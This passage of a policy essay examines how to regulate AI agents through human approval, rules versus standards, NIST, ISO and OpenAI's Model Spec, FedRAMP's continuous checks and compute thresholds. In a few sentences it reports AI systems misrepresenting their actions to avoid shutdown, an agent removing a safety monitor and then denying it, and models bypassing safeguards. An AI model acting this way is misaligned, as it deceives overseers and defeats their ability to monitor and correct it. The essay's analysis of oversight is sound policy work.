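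IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear. Tencent's coding agent, for instance, accompanies a long database command with a plain explanation that the command will make a backup and leave the original unchanged. This addresses the complaint about unreadable prompts, but the explanation comes from the system under review.

IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are still paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them or, as with Anthropic's 97%, that the agent is good. A stronger test would slip in a few requests that reviewers should refuse and count how many they approve.

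Reviewers also need records and the power to stop an agent. The security agencies want logs of the agent's tool use, decisions and privilege changes, kept where the agent can't write to them. In one of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A person should have to approve any such deletion. The agencies also want a way to interrupt a task and return to an earlier working version. IMDA adds that if no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

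### Which of these duties would survive more capable agents

Duties based on the organisation and the consequences of an action seem likely to last. However capable the model is, a payment to a stranger is hard to recover, and a weekly ceiling on payments limits the loss. Someone will still need to be accountable for each agent, and investigators will still need a record that the agent couldn't edit.

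The mechanisms behind these duties are less durable than the duties themselves. A permission limit works only if the agent can't bypass it, and models under test have already broken into real companies' systems. The security agencies recommend regular assessments of whether an agent can bypass its safeguards. A rule could reasonably require a new assessment whenever the supplier changes the model, since the new model may be able to bypass safeguards that stopped the old one.

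Some of the guidance is explicitly based on current weaknesses. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, citing immature security practices, evaluations and standards. Dayos likewise intends to reconsider its forbidden 10% as safeguards improve. A rule-maker who copies such a restriction into law should state what would justify lifting it, or it may remain after the reason for it has gone.

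Human approval also depends on the current limits of AI agents. An engineer can judge a proposed fix because the engineer understands the system at least as well as the agent does. As agents take on work that their supervisors couldn't do, the supervisors will depend more on the agents' own accounts of it. IMDA already warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, and the security agencies mention systems that misrepresent what they have done to avoid a shutdown. The rule should therefore still require a stop button, but it will become less effective if it relies on someone knowing when to press it. Both documents recommend independent monitoring software, which can help, although people then have to check the monitor.

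### Where a person should still review every action

Article 14(5) keeps the older arrangement for high-risk systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A stadium using such a system to find banned fans would need two employees to compare the faces before turning anyone away. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. This is awkward because a false match in those fields can do the most damage.

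There is a good argument for extending human review to every action the agent takes. A rule that requires approval only for consequential actions relies on someone predicting which actions those are, and agents are good at finding routes that nobody predicted. An email that looks routine can commit a letting agency to a contract. If staff must review everything, nobody has to classify actions in advance, and an inspector can easily check whether a signature is missing. Reviewing everything also keeps staff in practice at the work, which will matter when they have to switch the agent off.

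One objection to requiring human approval is that the signature may mean very little. A clerk with nine seconds for each action will approve nearly all of them, and when one goes wrong, the record will show that a human approved it. The agency can then blame the clerk, even though the review made the system hardly any safer. Evidence from programmers mostly supports this objection when reviewers face hundreds of prompts, but it is of little use for judging reviewers who see only a few cases a week and know that each one matters.

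Reviewing every action therefore makes sense if the actions are few and can wait, and if the reviewer can check them against something other than the agent's own account. Matching faces meets the last condition because both employees can look at the pictures. Returning a tenant's deposit meets it too. The agency's agent has no access to the deposits, but it could draft the deductions, and the manager could compare each draft with the inspection photographs before releasing the money. At ten minutes each, checking six deposits a month would take an hour. If the agency grows until there are 60 a day, checking them would take ten hours a day, and the agency should hire someone to share the work or let the drafts wait rather than cut each check to one minute.

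## Detailed instructions or general principles

The manager of the letting agency could tell staff to spend ten minutes checking each deposit deduction, or simply to check each one properly. "Ten minutes" is easier to follow and to audit. "Properly" will still make sense if the AI agent starts attaching photographs and estimates that take half an hour to read. Legal scholars call the ten-minute instruction a *rule*, because its author settles the content in advance. They call the other a *standard*, because somebody settles its content when applying it. (A technical standard, such as those ISO publishes, is a different thing and can contain both.)

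### What rules and standards cost

The best-known economic account of this choice comes from Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules cost more to write, since somebody has to find out what they should contain before any case arises. Standards cost more to apply. Everyone who must obey one has to work out what it means for them, and a court or inspector has to do the same work again afterwards. The extra work of writing a rule happens only once, so a rule pays when the same situation recurs often. In symbols, it pays when

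n > W / s

where n is the number of cases the rule will cover, W is the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, and s is what the rule saves each time someone applies it.

Suppose the manager wants to control what the agent agrees to pay plumbers. A table of maximum prices for each kind of repair takes 20 hours longer to write than the sentence "pay a reasonable price". But the table saves a clerk 12 minutes on each booking check, because the clerk doesn't have to call around to compare prices. The time saved equals the extra 20 hours after 100 bookings, which takes ten weeks at ten bookings a week.

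Rapid change matters because n depends on how long the rule stays valid. If an update in week six has the agent negotiating annual maintenance contracts instead of single repairs, the table will have covered 60 bookings and saved 12 hours, but taken 20 hours of work. This favours the standard at a small agency, but at one with 50 bookings a week the table would have saved 20 hours in two weeks. AI agents repeat some actions far more often than a clerk would, which favours rules, but they also get into more kinds of situation, each of them rare, which favours standards.

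Because of the pacing problem, a law about how AI agents work can be out of date before it binds anyone. Such a law is not worth the effort of writing, however much work it would have saved in each case, because there are no cases in which to apply it. A legislature in this position must leave such details to a general standard or to a body that can write rules faster.

Standards also have a disadvantage when the system acts quickly. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to behave as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires, and what a standard requires may be settled only after they have acted. An agent can make hundreds of bookings before a court decides what "reasonable" meant for the first one.

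Rules are often criticised as crude. A £500 limit on bookings, for example, stops the agent from replacing a boiler in January but lets it pay £480 for a tap. These mistakes happen because the limit is simple, not because it was fixed in advance. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats the precision of a legal command and the timing of its content as separate questions. A table covering 40 kinds of repair would also be fixed in advance, but it would lead to fewer mistakes. However, each entry would cover fewer bookings and could go out of date separately, so rapid change is a stronger argument against precise rules than against simple ones.

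### Frameworks that prescribe a process

Two widely used documents from 2023 fit neither of Kaplow's types neatly, because they mostly tell an organisation what process to follow and let it decide what results to aim for. One is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January of that year. It groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under the framework, an organisation should, for example, decide how much risk it will tolerate, define how people will oversee its AI systems, and be able to switch off a system that departs from its intended use.

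ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage AI. Unlike NIST's framework, it is designed for outside auditors to certify compliance. The organisation must assess its AI risks and the effects of its AI systems on people. It must also compare its controls with a list of 38, justify any it leaves out, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds.

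The letting agency would have done better with ISO/IEC 42001 than with its own policy on drafts. The standard requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, a rule that could be written without knowing anything about agents. Switching on the agent mode should therefore have prompted an assessment before the January review.

But neither document requires an agent's operator to achieve much. The agency could record that it tolerates £20,000 a week of unreviewed spending, name a clerk as the overseer, test the off switch every month, and have everything in order when the auditor came. The auditor might call the risk assessment careless, but couldn't point to a limit in the standard that the agency had exceeded. Under an ordinary legal standard, a court can eventually reject a firm's idea of what is reasonable. Here the firm largely decides that for itself,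 and if it decides badly, it's possible that nobody will correct it until something goes wrong.

NIST has added detail in separate documents called profiles, which apply the framework to one technology or setting. Its Generative AI Profile of July 2024 covers 12 risks, such as confident false statements and leaks of personal data, and suggests more than 200 actions. This is a sensible way to cope with change, since NIST can revise a profile without changing the framework. NIST has been slower to cover agents. A reference page titled *NIST AI 600-1* reported in spring 2026 that NIST had not announced an extension of the profile to agents and that its planned security controls for them had no date. The lawyers Farmer and Abutouq describe another profile, on AI and cybersecurity, that NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025.

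NIST has also begun an initiative on standards for agents, which, according to the law firm Pillsbury, covers their identity and permissions, how they work together, and how to test them. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a US think tank, found that the most frequent requests in comments to NIST on securing agents included a profile specifically for agents, narrow permissions, monitoring with a way to roll back, and enforcement by software that behaves predictably. Some of the commenters presumably sell such software, but people who already had a general framework were still asking for more specific instructions.

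### What OpenAI removed from its Model Spec

OpenAI has recently gone the other way, at least in part. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* is a long public description of how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by authority. Users and developers can't override a "root" instruction, but they can override a "user" instruction by asking explicitly. Context alone can override a "guideline".

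Much of that version concerned style. It told the model to sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, to format its answers in a particular markup language, and to respond with good humour when someone tests a microphone. Under the heading "Be curious", it showed three explanations of how two phones agree on an encryption key, one good, one too dry and one too florid. OpenAI conceded that a model could in theory derive some of this guidance from higher principles, but thought that doing so during a conversation was impractical and that written defaults made models more predictable.

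OpenAI was still defending explicit guidance in March 2026. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in a field like mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but can't determine which trade-offs between values to make. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, the public would have nothing specific to dispute and the model would make all the decisions. The essay also acknowledges that some instructions existed only because models weren't clever enough. For example, the Spec had advised earlier models to show their working on hard calculations before answering, which newer models learn to do in training. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update removed outdated guidance for models that predate such reasoning.

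The revision of October 29, 2026 was much larger. It reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance, and style should now adapt to people's preferences. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026) adds that style should also depend on context, language and culture. The Spec also now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", a term that had become outdated much as "drafts" did in the letting agency's policy.

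OpenAI's main reason, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining under human oversight.

Kaplow's comparison helps explain why it was reasonable to cut the rules on style. A rule saves the effort of judging each case, but a capable model can judge the right tone for a letter with almost no effort, so a rule about tone now saves very little. Mistakes are also easy to fix, because the user can ask for a different tone. Without the rule, tone is somewhat less predictable, so a supplier whose letter-writing tool relied on the old professional default may now want to specify the tone itself.

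Where mistakes could be serious, the Spec is still quite specific. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the list of absolute prohibitions unchanged. The revision also added firm instructions for agents. GPT must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test, and it should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules remain as defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. That seems right, so the revision is weak evidence for replacing rules with principles in general.

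Two of the changes are harder to defend as tidying up. Mowshowitz objects that the material deleted as "style" included an instruction to love humanity, which is more than a matter of style. The duty to control and communicate side effects also moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. That may make little practical difference, since users could already authorise a great deal. But an agent's side effects often fall on people who have no say in what the user overrides, such as the tenant whose appointment the letting agency's agent moved.

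### Can a general principle bind anyone?

One worry about the five values is that they will last because they forbid so little. If the letting agency's whole policy had been "the AI must act with care", it would not have needed rewriting when the agent mode arrived. It would also have done nothing about the £9,000 of bookings, since each could be defended as careful. Such a principle is hard to enforce even against someone acting in bad faith, because they usually know more about the circumstances than the inspector does. The same worry applies to Anthropic replacing fixed safety levels with arguments that its models are safe.

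OpenAI accepts part of this objection, calling "be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". It considers guidance useful if one reader can apply it to a realistic request and write an answer that another reader will recognise as clearly following or breaking it. "Act with care" fails this test by itself, so it needs supplementing.

Worked examples are one such addition. The Spec pairs short requests with acceptable and unacceptable answers, and OpenAI says these should usually be hard cases near a boundary. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer supplies the plan, and the unacceptable one begins by asking the user to consider the ethics. Reasonable people could disagree about that case, so the example is informative. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October revision is that several principles already determine the answers to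 many of its new examples, so those examples don't show what to do when the principles conflict. For the letting agency, a useful example would be a tenant with no heating, one plumber who can come today for £480, and another who can come on Thursday for £200.

Published interpretations serve a similar purpose after real cases have come up. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution, which also needs case law to settle questions its drafters didn't foresee. In Kaplow's terms, a decision that others can rely on turns part of a standard into a rule, so the next person with the same problem doesn't have to work out the answer again. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems do this for the AI Act before the courts have ruled. An authority can replace an interpretation without reopening the principle. But somebody has to keep writing interpretations, and a firm may have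 to act before the one it needs appears. OpenAI can write them quickly because it controls the whole Spec, which it updated at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. It usually writes the Spec for models no more than three months ahead.

A principle can also come with a measurable outcome, an approach FedRAMP now uses in its indicators for cloud services. OpenAI publishes test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, and reports that newer models comply better. Outside testing would be more convincing, since OpenAI writes the principles and the tests and also builds the models. Some measurement is necessary in any case, because even a clear instruction doesn't guarantee compliance. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. The Spec already had a section headed "Do not lie", but Constantin notes that a week before the revision,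 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

The letting agency could adopt the principle that its AI agent must not commit a flat's owner to spending the owner would refuse, and count how many bookings owners dispute each month. Unlike the table of plumbers' prices, that count would still be useful after the agent moved from single repairs to maintenance contracts. But disputes may come late or never, because owners may see the bills only at the end of the quarter and some never read them. The manager should therefore also keep a weekly spending ceiling, which is crude but takes five minutes to write.

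## From control lists to continuous evidence: the experience of cloud security

For more than a decade the US government has checked cloud services against a long list of security requirements, and it is now replacing most of that process. Cloud services are software or computing power that a provider runs and customers use over the internet. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in 2011 so that federal agencies wouldn't each have to examine the same service. A provider is assessed once, and every agency can use the result to decide for itself whether to adopt the service. Congress put the programme into law in December 2022.

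Cloud services, like AI agents, can be changed by their provider at any time without the customer doing anything. FedRAMP's history is therefore a long test of static checklists, though an imperfect one, because its budget, staff and leadership changed along with its rules.

### The catalogue and the plan

FedRAMP takes its requirements from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy *controls*, which are measures that protect a system, such as keeping logs or locking the server room. The catalogue numbers controls within families, so IA-2 is the second control in the identification and authentication family, and IA-2(1) is an addition to it. FedRAMP selects a fixed subset of the catalogue, called a baseline, for each level of damage that a breach of the service could do. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* lists 156 controls in the baseline for low-impact services,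 323 for moderate and 410 for high.

In the traditional process, known as Rev5 after the catalogue's fifth revision, the provider first writes a system security plan that explains how it implements every control in its baseline. Teuscher (2025), in *Automating the RMF*, reports that these plans often run from 800 to more than 1,000 pages. The provider then hires an independent assessor to test the controls and report the results, and draws up a plan to fix whatever failed. A federal agency reads these documents and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. After that, the provider submits security scans and an updated list of open weaknesses every month, and the assessor returns once a year.

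The process was never entirely static, but the monthly reports dealt mostly with known weaknesses, and the plan described the service as it was when somebody wrote it. A cloud provider may change its software several times a day, while a mistake in the plan could stay there until the next annual assessment. In a 2026 proposal for new labels, FedRAMP described Rev5 as a "point-in-time assessment based primarily on a review of filed paperwork".

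The catalogue also reached providers late. NIST published the fifth revision in September 2020, but FedRAMP didn't issue baselines based on it until May 2023. In the meantime, FedRAMP assessed new services against the fourth revision, from 2013. The delay made little difference for many controls, such as logging, because the need for them hadn't changed. But the fifth revision added a family of controls for supply chain risks, which come from using other companies' software. Three months after NIST published it, several US agencies discovered that attackers had entered their networks through an update to SolarWinds' network management software.

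### Time, cost and coverage

FedRAMP (2025) acknowledges that only a little more than 350 cloud services completed its process in its first 13 years. By late 2024, the final stage of authorisation took more than a year and sometimes almost two. A newcomer that managed to find a sponsoring agency could expect the whole process to take two to three years. Nearly 90 services were waiting for a decision, and FedRAMP had planned to complete 50 that year.

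*Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the use of FedRAMP authorisations at 24 large agencies rose by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023. But estimates of what an authorisation costs varied widely, and GAO couldn't establish the actual figure. Some agencies also admitted to using services that FedRAMP had not authorised, possibly in part because of the long wait.

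Agency staff were also worse off. Nearly every service authorised in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was a special government version of a commercial product, and FedRAMP concedes that these versions were less effective, lower in quality and more expensive. It's easier for providers to maintain a separate version that changes less often when a thousand-page plan must match the product and agencies must approve each significant change.

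The control list doesn't explain all of the delay, though. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, FedRAMP completed 144 authorisations, 131 of them under Rev5, and cut its final review to less than 30 days. It did this by moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog and having reviewers check that agencies had the information they needed to judge risk themselves, rather than try to eliminate all risk. Providers still had to write the plans and hire the assessors. When a checklist-based review is slow, adding reviewers or clarifying the review's purpose may therefore help before the checklist needs to be redesigned.

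### What authorisation did and did not show

In May and June 2023, hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people (Friedman, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board releases report on Microsoft Exchange intrusion*). The mailboxes were on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, and one belonged to US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Microsoft's cloud office software, including its email, had a FedRAMP authorisation.

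The hackers, a group called Storm-0558 that investigators link to China, used forged authentication tokens, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). A token is data that a service accepts as proof that somebody has already logged in. Microsoft signs its tokens with secret keys, and Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, found in 2024 that the key dated from 2016 and that Microsoft should have retired it long before. Microsoft had replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after an outage without an automatic method ready. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it sign tokens for organisations too.

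ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* reports that a customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion on 15 June when it detected suspicious activity in its email. The department had paid for more detailed logs than most customers received and had written its own alert. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", as quoted by MeriTalk, and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

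The authorisation meant that an assessor had tested a list of controls and an agency had accepted the result. The list included the relevant control, since NIST's catalogue has one on managing cryptographic keys. But an assessor examining the email service that agencies used had no obvious reason to ask about a key for consumer accounts. A short program could have found every signing key older than a year, if somebody had run it on the right keys. More frequent checks would have helped only if they had also had a wider scope.

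One intrusion can't show how much protection FedRAMP gives, because nobody knows how many attacks its controls prevented. In an earlier GAO report, users' opinions of the programme were rather lukewarm, with almost half of 24 agencies saying it had improved the security of their data.

In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive about compromised Cisco devices, and FedRAMP tried to alert cloud providers. FedRAMP says its messages "systematically failed" to reach them because the providers had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. An address on file can look correct for years while nobody reads the messages sent to it. According to FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026), every listed provider has had to meet requirements for a security inbox since January 2026. FedRAMP now sends test messages to these inboxes, and providers that don't deal with them can lose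 their approval.

### How FedRAMP 20x works

In July 2024 the White House budget office rescinded FedRAMP's old policy and called for more automation and a much larger choice of services. FedRAMP responded with a new route to approval, FedRAMP 20x, which it announced in March 2025 and tested in two pilots over the following year, according to its *Timeline*.

The new route replaces the account of each control with *Key Security Indicators*. An indicator is a short statement of a security outcome that the provider must be able to demonstrate, such as "Logs are persistently reviewed and audited." When FedRAMP published the first draft in April 2025, it argued that software could often work out the answer from a service's technical settings and reduce it to true or false. Under the rules as they have developed since, a provider goes through roughly these steps:

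1. It identifies the parts of its service that handle government customers' data or could affect it.
2. For each indicator it records a goal, the criteria for passing, what it will check, and how often. It notes which checks software performs and which need a person.
3. The software collects evidence from the running service, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program query another, and compares it with the criteria.
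4. The provider puts the results in a structured file that other software can read, following a template from FedRAMP.
5. An independent assessor verifies that the safeguards exist and that the checks measure what the provider says they measure.
6. After approval the checks keep running. The provider issues a report every three months.

A provider can also leave a measure out. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires the provider to validate either that the measure works as intended or that a senior official has accepted the reason for omitting it. This is more honest than requiring a plan in which every control looks complete.

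Some indicators are still hard to check automatically. One calls for the provider to review and demonstrate its executives' support for security. Software can confirm that the executives met to discuss security, but not that they would delay a product launch to fix a flaw.

FedRAMP has revised the indicators far more often than NIST revises its catalogue. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025) records nine versions between May and December of that year, though most of them only corrected or clarified the text. The number of indicators in the main editions has gone up and down:

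| Edition | Indicators | Themes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, April 2025 | 48 | 9 |
| First pilot, mid-2025 | 51 | 10 |
| Second pilot, December 2025 | 61 | 11 |
| Rules for 2026, June 2026 | 46 | 10 |

Published counts differ partly because the terminology changed. In the first pilot, "indicator" meant a whole theme, and the items under it were called "validations". Teuscher, for example, reports seven indicators with 51 validations, although FedRAMP (2025) grouped the same 51 under ten headings. FedRAMP gives the December total as 60 rather than 61, probably because one item told providers to address all the others.

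The drop to 46 indicators makes the new rules look lighter than they are. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) explains that ten of the missing indicators became ordinary rules, four on training were combined into one, and one was merged into a related indicator. It also warns that providers must follow more than 150 other rules in addition to the indicators.

### Multi-factor authentication under both systems

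Multi-factor authentication means proving who you are in at least two different ways, for instance with a password and a physical key. It is *phishing-resistant* if a fake website can't capture and reuse the proof. A code sent by text message isn't phishing-resistant, because people can be tricked into typing it into a fake site.

Suppose the supplier of the letting agency's AI agent has 212 staff accounts and wants to sell the agent to a US federal agency. Under Rev5, it has to meet several related controls in FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication*. One requires multi-factor authentication for accounts with special privileges, another requires it for all other accounts, and a third requires one of the factors to come from a separate device. FedRAMP also requires the method to be phishing-resistant. The supplier explains in its plan how it meets each control. In January, the assessor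 checks the settings, tests a sample of accounts, attaches screenshots and finds everything in order.

While fixing an outage one night in March, an engineer creates an administrator account protected only by a password and forgets to delete it. The plan still lists every account as using two-factor authentication. The assessor may find the account the following January, if it's in the sample.

Under 20x, the supplier would write a program that retrieves a list of all accounts and how each one logs in from its login system every night. The morning after the outage, the program reports that 212 of 213 accounts pass, so the result changes to false and somebody gets an alert. *Enforcing Phishing-Resistant MFA*, a page on the independent reference site myctrl.tools, suggests also tracking the share of users with each login method, so that an agency can see whether the weaker ones are disappearing.

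The gain from frequent checks is easy to calculate. If checks are T days apart, and a fault lasts for d days, which is less than T, the chance that any check falls within that time is

P = d / T

A fault that lasts a week has about a 2% chance of coinciding with a yearly check and a 23% chance with a monthly one. A nightly check will find it if the program can detect that kind of fault.

But the program checks only the accounts in the login system, so its result stays true even if engineers can also reach a database with a shared password. An assessor might find this out in five minutes by asking them how they get in when the login system is down. Multi-factor authentication also does nothing against a forged token, which the service accepts as proof that the login has already happened. This indicator could therefore have been true but useless while Storm-0558 was reading the Commerce Secretary's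 email.

The requirement has changed since the first pilot. Until 2026, phishing-resistant authentication had its own indicator. Providers must now use secure passwordless methods "when feasible", and otherwise strong passwords with phishing-resistant authentication. The new version will probably last longer, because it doesn't treat the password as permanent. Compliance is also harder to check automatically, because although a program can count the accounts that still have passwords, a person has to decide whether it was feasible to remove them.

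### Results from the pilots

Teuscher's field study is the most detailed account of the first pilot from a participant. Teuscher led the submissions for several cloud products in 2025 with one or two full-time engineers, using AI tools and evidence from earlier audits. The greatest savings came in assessment and authorisation, because a machine-readable file replaced the long written plan and live dashboards replaced much of the manual evidence. The team also saved work by adapting a security scanner so that they had no operating system to maintain, which removed a whole category of later checks.

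Teuscher advises providers to aim for an accurate picture of their risks rather than a perfect score. This is sensible, but whether providers follow the advice depends on how agencies react. If agencies prefer providers whose dashboards show every check passing, providers will learn to produce such dashboards.

The study covers only one participant's experience and doesn't compare hours, costs or security with an equivalent Rev5 application. FedRAMP aimed to automate the validation of at least 80% of requirements, but Teuscher doesn't say what share of the 51 the products achieved. Teuscher had also worked for a company that sells FedRAMP compliance software. That experience is useful, but it may favour an optimistic view of automation.

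The products were also relatively easy cases. The first pilot admitted only low-impact services built on a cloud platform that FedRAMP had already authorised, and FedRAMP looked for applicants with a recent security audit. Assessors had therefore already checked the data centre's physical security under the old system. One or two engineers may be enough to add automated evidence to that work, but the study can't show that they could replace it.

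FedRAMP approved an initial 12 of 26 submissions in the first pilot and eight of 14 in the second, which tested moderate-impact services. It opened the route to everyone in June 2026, as FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced, and began taking applications in August. This was about five months later than planned, partly because a government shutdown delayed the second pilot. The programme needs people to keep revising its rules, but in late 2025 it had almost ten unfilled posts and a hiring freeze.

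FedRAMP has renamed authorisation "certification" and replaced the impact levels with classes. Class A is a new entry level, and B, C and D roughly correspond to low, moderate and high. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification in autumn 2026. By early November, seven services had Class A, nearly 100 products had begun the process, and OpenAI's ChatGPT was among those with a Class C certification from the pilot. No service had full certification in Class B or D. FedRAMP (2026) proposed requirements for a Class D pilot only in October, so the new method has not yet been shown to work on the most sensitive systems.

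The two systems will run side by side for some time. The new rules become mandatory for everyone in January 2027, and FedRAMP will accept new Rev5 applications until June of that year. The annual assessment will also remain. From January 2027 an independent assessor must examine every indicator once a year, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). This precaution is reasonable because somebody has to check that the automated checks still work.

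It is too early to say whether 20x makes services safer. It has made some approvals quicker and some evidence more current, but FedRAMP hasn't published a comparison of security incidents under the two systems and lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the services from the pilots.

### What carries over to AI

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) covers logins, logs, backups, encryption and staff training, among other things, but none of its 46 indicators concerns what an AI model outputs or does. A certified service could therefore keep its customers' data secure and still give them wrong answers. An official who sees that ChatGPT or Perplexity has a FedRAMP certification might mistakenly conclude that the government has checked the AI.

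The method transfers well to the limits around an AI agent. The letting agency's agent has an account, a list of mailboxes it may open, a weekly spending ceiling and a log it can't edit. A program could check all four every night. If a supplier's update had given the agent access to the mailbox with the job applications, the manager would find out the next morning instead of in January. Most of the controls that the IMDA and the security agencies recommend for agents, such as separate identities and narrow permissions, are settings of this kind.

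The agent's behaviour is different, because no setting records whether it will choose a sensible plumber. The supplier has to give it test jobs and infer from the results how it will do on others. If it makes a serious mistake on a proportion p of jobs, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest error rate that the clean result leaves reasonably plausible:

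p ≈ 3 / n

A run of 300 test jobs without a serious mistake rules out, with 95% confidence, a serious error rate above about 1%. At 50 repairs a week, a 1% rate would still mean a serious mistake every two weeks on average. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the supplier would need about 30,000 tests without a serious mistake. The nightly program that counts login methods doesn't have to estimate from a sample, because it reads every account.

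The calculation also assumes that the test jobs resemble the real ones and that the agent treats both the same way. The first assumption can easily fail, as Anthropic's shopkeeping agent did much worse at a newspaper's headquarters than in the company's own offices. A new model may also behave differently throughout, in which case the old results are weak evidence of how it will perform.

Cloud security rests on inference too, since a login setting isn't the same thing as security, and a long list of correct settings didn't keep Storm-0558 out. But engineers understand quite precisely how a physical key stops a stolen password from working, so they know what requiring one protects against. No one can yet explain in the same way which mistakes a particular setting in an AI model prevents. Evidence about behaviour therefore has to come from tests before release and records of real work afterwards.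 Software can collect both continuously, but only as samples, and the reports should state how large the samples were.

Automated checks can also turn into a new checklist. FedRAMP anticipates this and, in its guidance on the indicators, urges providers not to approach them "from a traditional compliance standpoint". It leaves the choice of measurements largely to each provider, which suits very different services, and reminds providers that they are competing to show agencies the best ones. But this gives providers a strong incentive to choose measurements on which they do well. Two providers may also define success differently, which makes it harder for an agency to compare them.

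A letting agency could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Its nightly check might confirm only that the AI agent has a spending ceiling, and still pass after somebody raises the ceiling from £2,000 to £200,000. The manager may also stop reading the bookings because the dashboard has been green for months. An outdated dashboard can be harder to spot than an outdated yearly checklist, because it shows that morning's date even if nobody has asked for two years whether it measures the right things.

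FedRAMP's test messages are a good model here because they test the safeguard directly instead of relying on a report about it. The manager could do something similar a few times a year, without telling the clerks beforehand. In one test, the manager could ask the agent for a repair that costs more than the ceiling. In another, the manager could give the agent access to a mailbox it shouldn't see, containing only invented letters, and time how long anybody takes to notice.

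## Training compute and other numerical thresholds

Testing how dangerous a new model could be is slow and expensive, and it can't start until the model exists. Lawmakers who wanted to single out the most capable models therefore chose a proxy, *training compute*, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

Training compute was a reasonable choice of threshold. For years, models did better at most tasks when they had more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from more text, both of which require more compute. Developers also have to reserve chips months ahead, so they know before training begins roughly how much compute they will use and whether a law will apply.

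### Estimating a model's training compute

The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict what comes next. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to six operations.

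Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens. With 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) it can train a model with

N = 10^25 / (6 × 15 × 10^12) ≈ 111 billion

parameters. With 10^26 operations it can train one with about 1.1 trillion. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25.

Many newer models are *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a small component sends each token to a few groups of parameters and the rest go unused. For these models, N has to be the number of parameters used for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion for each token needs about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, a tenth of what it would need if it used them all. A model's total size is therefore a poor guide to its training compute.

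### Where four rules draw the line

| Rule | Line | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes that the model has systemic risk | In force |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report its training plans and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish safety information, and more of it if its revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
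| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10^26 | Similar duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

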